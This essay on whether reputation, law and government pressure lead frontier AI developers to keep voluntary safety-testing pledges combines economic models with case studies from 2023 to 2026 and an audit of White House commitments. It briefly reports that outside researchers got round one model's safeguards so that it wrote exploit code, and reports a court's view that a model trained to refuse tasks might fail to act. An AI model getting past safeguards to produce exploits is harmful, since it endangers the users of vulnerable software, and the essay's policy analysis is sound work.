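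AI developers have another excuse for withholding information. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that details of safeguards and stress tests could expose security weaknesses, and that developers may also be reluctant to publish results that show poor safeguards. A customer who finds a gap in a system card cannot tell which reason applies. Long documents raise a related problem because readers may take in only a few of the facts. Milgrom showed that when a buyer is limited in this way, the seller presents the most favourable facts, and a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those presented.

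I think the most serious mismatch is in the word "quality".

In Grossman's and Milgrom's models, buyers pay for quality that benefits them, whereas frontier AI tests mainly measure abilities that could hurt other people. A security firm might pay more for a model that is good at hacking. If so, a worrying result wouldn't lower the price, and pressure to test would have to come from staff, the public or the government.

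### A reputation that companies share

An accident can also damage companies that had no part in it. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) builds on the idea of a "reputation commons", which King, Lenox and Barnett proposed in 2002. When outsiders cannot judge companies separately, the industry has a single reputation that any member can spoil. News of contaminated spinach, for example, hurt sales of all salad products. After the Three Mile Island accident, the founding chairman of the US nuclear industry's safety institute said that each licensee was "a hostage of each other licensee".

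Governments sometimes punish a whole industry when they cannot tell which companies caused harm. US officials, for example, could not work out which companies had contributed to toxic waste dumps, so they charged all chemical producers for the clean-up.

Each company gains from its rivals' care but also has a reason to leave the spending to them. Suppose a precaution costs one of five companies 15 and prevents expected damage of 40, spread equally over all five. The company would save only 8, so it does nothing, although the group would gain 25. If half the damage fell on the company that had the accident, it would save 20 and take the precaution without any agreement.

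Companies are less tempted to free-ride when the public can tell them apart. Frontier developers are few and well known, and the class action over the Hugging Face attack named OpenAI rather than the industry as a whole. Yet six companies signed the Joint Commitment two months later. A shared reputation could explain why they signed, but so could pressure from the White House.

Barnett and King described two ways in which an industry programme can protect its members. The first is to prevent punishment of the whole industry, either by making operations safer or through lobbying and reassuring publicity, which may repair a reputation without preventing accidents. The second is to help outsiders identify the better companies. This requires that joining be worthwhile for good performers but not for poor ones, that someone credible check compliance, and that outsiders be able to reward or punish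 individual companies. The Joint Commitment relies on auditors hired by the companies, and its published terms would have done little to deter a careless developer from signing.

### Simulations of AI companies

In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) tested whether reputation could lead AI creators to develop safely without any law. In their simulation, creators choose whether to pay extra for safety, and users choose whether to adopt a product. Users can pay for good journalism, which identifies a creator's conduct correctly with probability q, or follow free media that guess at random. Both groups gradually copy whichever strategies earn more.

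If every user follows the good media, a safe creator makes a sale with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Safety is more profitable when (2q − 1) × b > c, where b is the creator's gain from a sale and c is the extra cost of safety. With the study's standard values of 0.9 for q and 0.4 for b, this holds for costs below 0.32. In the simulations, cooperation broke down at a cost of about 0.25, presumably because some users never followed the good media. If journalists were right only three times in four (q = 0.75), safety would be more profitable only at costs below 0.2.

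In a model by Correia da Fonseca and colleagues, reputation often kept products safe, but 38.6% of the starting points led to a market where every creator was unsafe and no user adopted anything. Other runs cycled. Once most products were safe, users stopped paying for journalism and adopted everything, which let unsafe creators spread until journalism was worth paying for again. Pressure on AI companies to accept testing might fade in the same way during a year with few incidents. The model leaves out harm to people other than the user, so it probably overstates what reputation can do about frontier risks.

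*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a race for a large prize. Safe teams spend more and move more slowly, while unsafe teams may lose everything in a disaster. When an unsafe team is 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is between about 33% and 78%, the teams would do better if all were safe, but they drift towards unsafe work. Below about 33%, unsafe work is best for the group in the model. That threshold is far too high for frontier AI, because in the model a team that has a disaster loses its prize but harms no bystanders.

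Han and colleagues then let teams commit to safety and penalized those that committed and cheated. This reduced unsafe work in the dilemma range without punishing low-risk teams that had made no commitment. When punishment was inefficient, however, teams that committed and cheated survived. Teams in this model join voluntarily but are penalized if they cheat, so the result offers little support for commitments without penalties. Han and colleagues suggested that one penalty could be damage to a cheat's public reputation, which would require public evidence of the cheating.

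### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard account of legal deterrence in a 1968 article on crime. Applied to a company, it says that the company complies when

C < p × F

where C is the cost of complying, p is the probability that the authorities detect and punish a violation, and F is the penalty. If compliance costs $10 million, a 20% chance of a $30 million fine is worth only $6 million, and a company that cares only about money breaks the rule. Doubling either the fine or the chance of detection raises the expected penalty to $12 million, and the company complies.

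*Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) applies similar reasoning to audits that check whether AI operators have removed particular data from their models. In one version, the auditor announces how intensively it will inspect, and the operator then decides how thoroughly to comply.

A company also suffers a reputational loss, R, if its violation becomes public, so the condition for complying becomes C < p × (F + R). With the original fine and a 20% chance of detection, $25 million in lost business raises the expected loss to $11 million, enough to make the company comply. A modest fine can therefore deter violations if the finding is public. Breaking a voluntary promise carries no fine, so the lost business would have to exceed $50 million to make the company comply. If nobody inspects, p is close to zero and even a huge potential loss has little deterrent effect.

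### Promises made to avert a law

A company may also make a promise because it expects a worse outcome without one. In 1998 the economists Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli modelled a regulator and a polluter that negotiate a voluntary agreement while a law remains possible. In a simplified version for AI, a law that would require 100 units of testing has a one-in-four chance of passing. The cost of testing rises with the square of the amount, so 100 units cost 10,000 and 50 units cost 2,500.

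The company's expected cost under the threat is a quarter of 10,000, or 2,500, so it will promise up to 50 units to remove the threat. An official who waits for the law can expect 25 units and should accept any reliable promise above that. The bargain falls between 25 and 50, depending on who negotiates better. The promise shrinks if the law is less likely to pass. At a 4% chance, the range is between 4 and 20.

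Segerson and Miceli found that a voluntary agreement could protect the environment better or worse than legislation would, depending on the strength of the threat to legislate, each side's bargaining power and the cost of public funds. An agreement can do better than a law if the threat is strong and the agreement gives the company a cheaper way to reach the same goal.

In a 2000 paper, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett modelled citizens, instead of a regulator, as the source of pressure on companies. Citizens have to spend time and money to campaign for a law, so companies can offer just enough to make the campaign not worth it. If a law would bring citizens benefits of 100 and the campaign would cost them 30, a promise worth 70 is enough. If the campaign would cost 80, companies need to offer only 20. Both sides can gain because they avoid the cost of a political fight, but citizens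 who have given up their campaign may struggle to organise again if a company later breaks its promise.

The US record fits this account only loosely. Under this account, alarm about the Hugging Face attack should have strengthened the threat of a law and led companies to make a stronger promise, but the Joint Commitment that followed did not publicly offer government testing.

### How a rule can backfire or help the companies it binds

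A binding rule can also lower safety if it applies to the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a developer of a general-purpose model and a specialist that adapts it for customers. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. Each company's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds.

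Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the companies split equally. Without a rule, each adds 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1 and each company earns 0.75. If a regulator makes the specialist alone responsible for reaching 0.9, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.9, the developer's profit rises to 0.9, and the specialist's drops to 0.09.

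Stronger rules for both companies have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach a safety level of 1 and the finished product must reach 2, safety doubles and each company earns 1. Neither company would spend that much on its own, because the other would receive half of the extra revenue. This gives companies an honest reason to ask for binding rules, although the result depends on customers paying for safety.

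### Predictions that evidence can test

Reputation alone should be enough to get companies to join voluntary testing when bad products harm the buyers themselves, results are public, the test costs little relative to sales, and everyone knows which companies could have taken the test. The best companies should then join first, weaker ones should follow, and untested products should sell for less. If results are secret, either almost all companies or almost none should join, and members should be no safer than outsiders unless officials visibly act on the results.

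Economic models predict that reputation will fail to keep companies to their promises when the harm falls on third parties or when outsiders cannot check compliance. For instance, a company might publish a promised document on time but give testers as little access as it can. If companies make promises mainly to avert a law, the models predict that they will make most of them when a bill looks likely to pass and weaken them once it fails.

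Law and reputation should reinforce each other when enforcement produces public evidence. One sign of this would be a company losing far more in sales or market value than it paid in fines. Banerjee and colleagues found that public information can increase voluntary disclosure, contrary to the usual expectation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) describes an earlier result that developers built AI safely only when users' trust in them depended on how effective regulators were.

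Law can also weaken reputational incentives. Grossman argued that a broad duty to disclose leads sellers who fear lawsuits to publish so much that buyers can no longer find what matters. He still saw a case for such a duty when quality is so hard to define that buyers don't know what to ask. Many buyers of frontier models are probably in that position.

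## What happened to companies that stayed out, came late or dropped a pledge

Since 2023, several leading AI developers have published safety documents late, refused to sign a code or withdrawn a promise. Critics objected publicly and by name, but the companies lost little that outsiders could measure. Anthropic suffered much larger visible losses when the US government acted against it twice in 2026, though neither action was punishment for refusing to be tested.

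### Early access for the British institute

In June 2023 Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give his government "early or priority access" to their models for safety research. At the Bletchley Park summit that November, governments and leading developers agreed that both had a role in testing new models before and after release. Politico reported in April 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not let the UK institute test their newest models before release, and that only Google DeepMind had come close to allowing it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to do. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to satisfy testers in every country.

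It is debatable whether the companies broke a promise. "Priority access" could mean access soon after release, and the summit's published statement set no deadline for any company to hand over a model.

The companies became more cooperative after Politico's story. Anthropic let the UK institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before launch, and by November 2024 both Anthropic and OpenAI were saying that they tested their newest models with the British and American institutes, according to *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* (Miller, 2024). Embarrassment may have helped, but there are other possible explanations. The UK institute was less than six months old when the story appeared and was still building its tests, and the companies made new promises in Seoul a month later. Investors showed no sign of caring, as OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion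 to $157 billion in autumn 2024.

In 2026 the institute lost access again, for a different reason. The White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), published in September. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1, which it was offering only to American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Earlier in September, Sam Altman had said that working closely with the institutes in the US, the UK and elsewhere would become more important, CBS News reported.

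Anyone who only counted submissions would record a lapse by Anthropic here, although the company was apparently doing what its own government wanted.

### Late and missing system cards

Google promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish a report on each significant new model, and it made similar promises in Seoul. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, its most capable model at the time, without a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product team, told TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that the card would come when the model was generally available. Google published a short card on 16 April and added more about its safety tests later that month.

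In August 2025, in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. They asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish its safety evaluations on a fixed timetable. Google told *Time* that it was honouring its commitments and that the UK institute and other outsiders had tested the model. The parliamentarians had the stronger argument, because Google had opened the "experimental" model to free users within days and the label did not reduce the risk to them.

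Google's practice then improved. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a model card and a separate report on severe risks at launch, and said it had given the UK institute early access. This is the best sign in these cases that criticism changed a company's conduct. But in September California had passed a law requiring frontier developers to publish similar information from January 2026, so Google also had a legal reason to prepare. Google did not visibly lose users over the lapse. By Google's count, the Gemini app grew from 400 million monthly users in May 2025 to 650 million in October.

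OpenAI also relied on a label when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. It said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. A promise that covers only "frontier" or "significant" models lets the company decide which models count.

xAI waited longer than Google. It had signed the Seoul commitments and had already missed its own deadline of May 2025 for a final safety framework. On 9 July it released Grok 4 without a system card. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, called its handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the release "reckless". Both worked for competitors, though they also had the expertise to judge. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published the card on 20 August, 42 days after the release.

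On 14 July, five days after the release, the Pentagon nonetheless announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

Other agencies used Grok very little. Reuters' *Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* examined more than 400 government uses of AI that named a supplier, and found that only three involved xAI or Grok, compared with 234 for technology based on OpenAI's models. Vineet Jain, chief executive of the software company Egnyte, thought this suggested that Grok lacked the security rigour that government requires. The low use should not be blamed on the missing card, because the records covered 2025 and agencies could buy Grok through the government's central purchasing office only from that September. Grok had also posted antisemitic messages on X the day before the Grok 4 launch, which probably put off more buyers than the missing card did. On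 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added Grok to the AI platform that its staff use, according to Qazinform's *Pentagon adds Grok to its AI platform alongside ChatGPT*.

### Meta, and the search for a company that skipped the 2026 review

In July 2025, Meta publicly refused to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The European Commission warned that companies that did not sign would have to prove compliance in other ways and might face closer scrutiny.

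Meta's revenue rose 26% in the next quarter. That shows very little about how refusing affected the company, because Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising and the Commission could not fine model developers under the Act until August 2026.

Meta was also the last of the large American developers to join the US reviews. The Next Web (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reported that in June 2026 the White House was pressing Meta to accept reviews that its rivals had already joined. Meta did not confirm this. On 4 August it attended the White House meeting at which, Nolan found, the companies agreed to the proposed framework. Meta had several reasons to change its mind in the intervening six weeks. Its reluctance had become public, officials were asking for its cooperation, and the government had just shown with Anthropic how severely it could treat a developer. The final framework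 also excluded open models, which Meta had released for years, so joining may have become less of a burden.

No company is publicly known to have skipped the 2026 review, but some may have. CBS News pointed out that neither the administration nor the developers have to say who took part. In November the White House's cyber office refused to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an agreement the two had reached after a lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

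Companies can still announce their own participation. Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". If every developer made such an announcement for every major model, outsiders would start to notice when one didn't.

### Promises that companies withdrew

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new team, which would work on how to control AI much more capable than people, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far, to be used over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to that share. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left that month and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Leike soon joined Anthropic.

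OpenAI is the clearest case of a company losing senior staff after failing to keep a safety promise. But the cause is uncertain, because Sutskever had also taken part in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November. OpenAI still raised money that autumn at nearly twice its earlier valuation.

Anthropic withdrew a more important promise. From 2023 its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to stop training more powerful models if it could not make them adequately safe. On 24 February 2026 it published a new version that dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what its rivals did. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping if competitors were racing ahead. The company instead promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of safety goals.

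Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a pause by one careful company might only hand the lead to less careful ones. But Anthropic could foresee that problem in 2023, when the pledge helped it stand out from its rivals. It had hoped that other developers and governments would adopt similar rules. If a company keeps a promise to pause only while its rivals would pause too, outsiders should give it much less credit for the promise.

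Investors did not visibly mind. Olson reported that Anthropic had raised money at a $380 billion valuation earlier that February, and that by September many people expected it to seek a $2 trillion valuation in its stock market listing.

The organised criticism came nine months after the change, on 18 November 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cited the February decision. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. The center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. It is too early to see any effect on Anthropic's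 customers or its listing. Hendrycks, who co-founded the center, advised xAI when it released Grok 4, so readers may reasonably ask whether the center judges all developers by the same standard.

The statement could also discourage other companies from making strong promises. Critics can accuse Anthropic of dropping its pledge to pause, but not a rival that never made one, even if the rival's conduct is worse.

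### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk over a contract dispute, not for refusing to be tested. Anthropic had a testing agreement with CAISI throughout and renegotiated it while the designation was in force, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (May 2026).

Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. The Pentagon demanded "all lawful use" of its Claude models, but Anthropic refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that they would remove the company from the government's supply chain, and Hegseth made the formal determination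 on 3 March. The department then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

Hegseth made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The first law covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that this did not include openly enforcing a contract's limits. She also found that the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the court granted a permanent injunction.

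On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulating it, whatever Anthropic's motive. He thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a critical defence system using Claude would fail to act when needed. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that Congress meant the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

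The technology trade association CCIA called the decision troubling in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* noted that the government could now use FASCSA against other American suppliers whose restrictions get in its way.

Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those who supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November. By 20 November the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree to a rehearing, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Defence contractors still have to keep Anthropic's products out of the work that the order covers.

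Anthropic's direct loss was small because government contracts bring in little of its revenue, and the dispute also won it some customers. The day after the February announcement, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. This was one of the few quick, visible responses by ordinary users in any of these cases, and it rewarded a company for defying the government.

### The export controls of June 2026

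Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later it received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

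The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get round Fable's safeguards. With their method, the model identified several software flaws and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK institute and private testers had all helped to attack the safeguards before launch. The company argued that if officials recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, frontier developers could release almost nothing.

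*Suspending Fable 5 access* cites an Axios report that the administration had privately asked Anthropic to pause the release and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic may have been penalized partly for that refusal. If the account is right, the episode shows the risk of refusing a delay, which a company can do even if it accepts testing.

Before the directive, the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It had also said in advisory opinions since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. The letter cited a rule on foreign military intelligence that is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the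 directive.

On 26 June the government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day, after nearly three weeks offline. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

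Anthropic also promised designated government partners expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power to support the tests. It said the list mixed existing work with new proposals, so the controls cannot have prompted all of it. But Lutnick wrote that he could reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw the letter. Anthropic could therefore lose its foreign users if it broke its voluntary promises.

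In March the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for restrictions it considered too strict, and in June the Commerce Department penalised the company for safeguards it considered too weak. Other developers could not tell from these two disputes how cautious to be.

### Tying contracts to testing

The government could apply its buying power more predictably by making tests a condition of contracts. A 2024 bill by senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis, which Congress did not pass, would have required safety terms in federal AI contracts and made agencies assess a system's risks before using it. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to ask suppliers of large language models for system cards or similar documents, though it was carrying out an order about political bias in AI. Neither measure would have required a developer to submit an unreleased model to CAISI.

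It is unclear how much a developer would give up to keep government work. Anthropic could easily replace the revenue. But xAI and its competitors have sold their products to federal agencies for almost nothing (Grok was 42 cents per agency), partly so that government staff get used to them. Companies that accept such prices evidently expect later benefits, and might well agree to a test to keep those benefits. Requiring a test in the contract would be fairer than the measures against Anthropic, because a company would know the terms before deciding whether to accept them. The requirement would give a developer that doesn't want to sell to the government little reason to agree to a test.

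### The argument that voluntary review is licensing in practice

Critics of the June 2026 order think its voluntary review will end up working like a licensing system, in which a company needs official permission to release a model.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, reportedly made this argument when he phoned him on 21 May, shortly before Trump called off the signing. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) replied a few days later in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the drafters had foreseen the objection and added a disclaimer to address it. They accepted that a voluntary programme can become the model for a compulsory one. But they thought that without an agreed process, officials would still get access to models through private contacts, on terms that changed from case to case. They warned that the government would overreact after a serious attack.

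Events in June partly supported both sides. Ten days after signing the order, the administration required an actual licence for two models, so developers do have to consider whether officials will object to a release. But Lutnick used export law, which he could have done without the order, so blocking the order would not have protected Anthropic. Frazier and Rozenshtein were also too hopeful about what a settled process would achieve, since the controls began when one company took its concerns about a competitor to senior officials.

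Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute revised the criticism after the White House decided to keep the August framework secret. He argued in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Homeland Security News Wire) that the scheme "risks becoming as prescriptive as a licensing regime". Outsiders can't check the criteria, so they may suspect that a company won approval through political connections, or that officials held back a model for political reasons. He also asked whether a developer would still be liable for harm after the government had accepted a false safety claim. *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (BBB National Programs, 2026) pointed out that the order offers participating companies no legal protection.

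I find this version more convincing than Sacks's. A licensing law would normally publish its criteria, require officials to give reasons, and allow an appeal. Under the current arrangement, a company may have to wait for approval as if it needed a licence, but without any of those protections. Anthropic objected to the procedure in June, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

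The evidence for licensing in practice is still limited, mainly to the controls on Anthropic and the delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials allowed both companies to proceed within weeks. Nobody has shown that the government used the August review to stop a release.

### Comparing the costs, and why cases cannot settle the cause

The visible reputational damage was mostly small. Google received a critical letter from parliamentarians, rivals' researchers publicly criticised xAI, and OpenAI lost two senior scientists. The government's actions, by contrast, shut Anthropic out of defence work and led it to switch off two of its newest products for all users, one for two weeks and the other for almost three. The government also got a quicker response than the critics did. Anthropic built a new safeguard and offered more access within 18 days, whereas xAI took 42 days to publish a card about tests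 that its adviser said it had already run.

But the comparison doesn't show what would happen to a developer that refused testing. The government acted against Anthropic over contract terms and a weakness in its safeguards, and Anthropic was among the developers that had worked longest with government testers. The closest thing to a refusal in the US was Meta's delay, and officials seem to have responded by trying to persuade the company. They might treat an open refusal much more harshly, or do nothing.

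There are also very few cases, and all of them are known because they made news. A late document from a little-known developer may attract no attention, which would make public criticism look more common than it is. But these cases are at least as likely to understate the effect of reputation, because nobody writes a story about a company that publishes a system card on time for fear of what happened to Google. Reputation may have most of its effect in such unreported cases.

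Rapid growth also hides lost sales. Suppose distrust costs a company 5% of its sales in a year when sales would otherwise have doubled. Its revenue still rises by 90%, and outsiders see no damage. To measure the loss, they would need to know how much the company would have sold if it had kept its promise.

In nearly every case, other events could also explain what happened to the company. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment three days before Trump and Hegseth announced the ban, so any customers or staff it gained or lost that spring could have been reacting to either. Even judges with access to the government's own records disagreed about its motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking out, while Katsas found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing a contract term.

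## Audits of earlier AI safety pledges

Audits score many companies against the same promise, including companies whose conduct never made the news, so they give a better idea of how often AI developers keep their promises. The average company that signed the 2023 White House commitments had public evidence of doing about half of what it promised. It is much harder to tell from these audits whether the promises changed anything.

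### Sixteen companies and 480 scores

The most detailed audit is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). It covers all 16 signatories: seven companies that signed in July 2023, eight that signed that September, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. The White House set out eight commitments in a three-page document that didn't specify how to judge whether a company had met them.

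The researchers used the pledge's own wording to divide the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored the 16 companies on each, for a total of 480 scores. They searched documents the companies had published by the end of 2024, such as system cards, research papers and blog posts, and used an AI search tool to look for anything they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it had chosen to publish.

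Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people guessing at random would agree on about half of such questions, so the scores depended quite heavily on judgement. Wang and colleagues blamed much of the disagreement on the pledge's vagueness. One indicator, for example, was whether a company was "protecting children".

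The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, compared with more than 15 months for the others.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Companies at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% | 1 |
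| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% | 0 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% | 0 |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 3 | 17% | 11 |

The 92% is misleading because half of the companies had no flagship model that produced audio or images and received full marks by default. Without those default points, the average across all commitments would fall from 53% to about 50%.

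The paper also gives two average scores for the security of model weights, 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. They differ because Palantir, which doesn't appear to develop frontier models, gets zero in the first and full marks by default in the second. Without Palantir, the average is 18%, so 17% is the better guide.

All 16 companies described what their models could do, which they would want to tell customers anyway. At most five earned any points for securing their model weights, not counting the marks Palantir received by default. This fits the economic models, in which sellers readily disclose facts that raise the price.

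### What a zero means

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The companies promised to protect unreleased weights, including by "limiting access to model weights to those whose job function requires it". To award the point for this measure, Wang and colleagues required a company to show publicly that only authorised staff who needed the weights for their work could access them. Restrictions on access to data or code didn't count.

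The Canadian developer Cohere said on its public security page that only authorised employees who needed access for their role could use its cloud infrastructure and "other sensitive tools". Cohere may well keep its weights on that infrastructure, but it didn't mention weights on the page, so the researchers gave it a zero.

A score of zero therefore means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Cohere might still protect its weights very well. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required publication, so Cohere had not promised to publish its security measures. Developers also have a good reason to keep such measures private, since the details could help thieves steal the weights.

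An awarded point can be just as hard to interpret. Google earned one on the same indicator for limiting access to staff who needed it for business purposes. The published justification for that point doesn't mention weights either, and it is hard to see why Google's statement passed and Cohere's failed. Still, Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed more about their controls without obvious harm, so other companies could probably do the same.

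### Scores on red-teaming and information sharing

Red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do, is one of the two commitments closest to pre-release testing. OpenAI and Anthropic scored 100% on it, while Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir and Salesforce scored zero.

Some of these companies had done red-teaming. Apple said it had used internal and external participants, but Wang and colleagues decided this didn't amount to the "detailed" regime in the pledge. Salesforce had run 19 internal exercises and two external ones but hadn't shown what risks they covered. Cohere, by contrast, earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. A reader who saw only the scores would probably think Cohere used outside testers and Apple did not.

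The third indicator for red-teaming was whether the tests covered every risk named in the pledge, including a model's ability to copy itself and its use of tools, meaning other software. Google didn't get a point for this indicator because its tests didn't cover tool use. Anthropic did get one, but the short justification for it doesn't mention tool use either, which is another reason to give little weight to small differences between companies' scores.

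The average score for information sharing was higher, at 53%, partly because every company got one of the four points just for joining a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. On the other three indicators, the average was about 38%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with government, because of their 2024 agreements to let the institute test their models. Just over half of the companies shared information with other companies. Meta believed it had met the commitment by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure.

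By that standard, Google and Microsoft would presumably earn the government point today because of their May 2026 agreements with CAISI. xAI made a similar agreement, although it had never signed the White House pledge.

Some low scores are misleading because the pledge covered only certain models. The July 2023 version applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, and the September version to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. A company that released no such model could score badly without having broken its promise.

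### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 made a promise that was easier to check. Each would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company had to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and explain what it would do if a model reached one. It also had to promise not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold.

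As of March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, included ten of the sixteen original signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI, which had published only a draft. It did not include IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi or the Chinese developer Zhipu.

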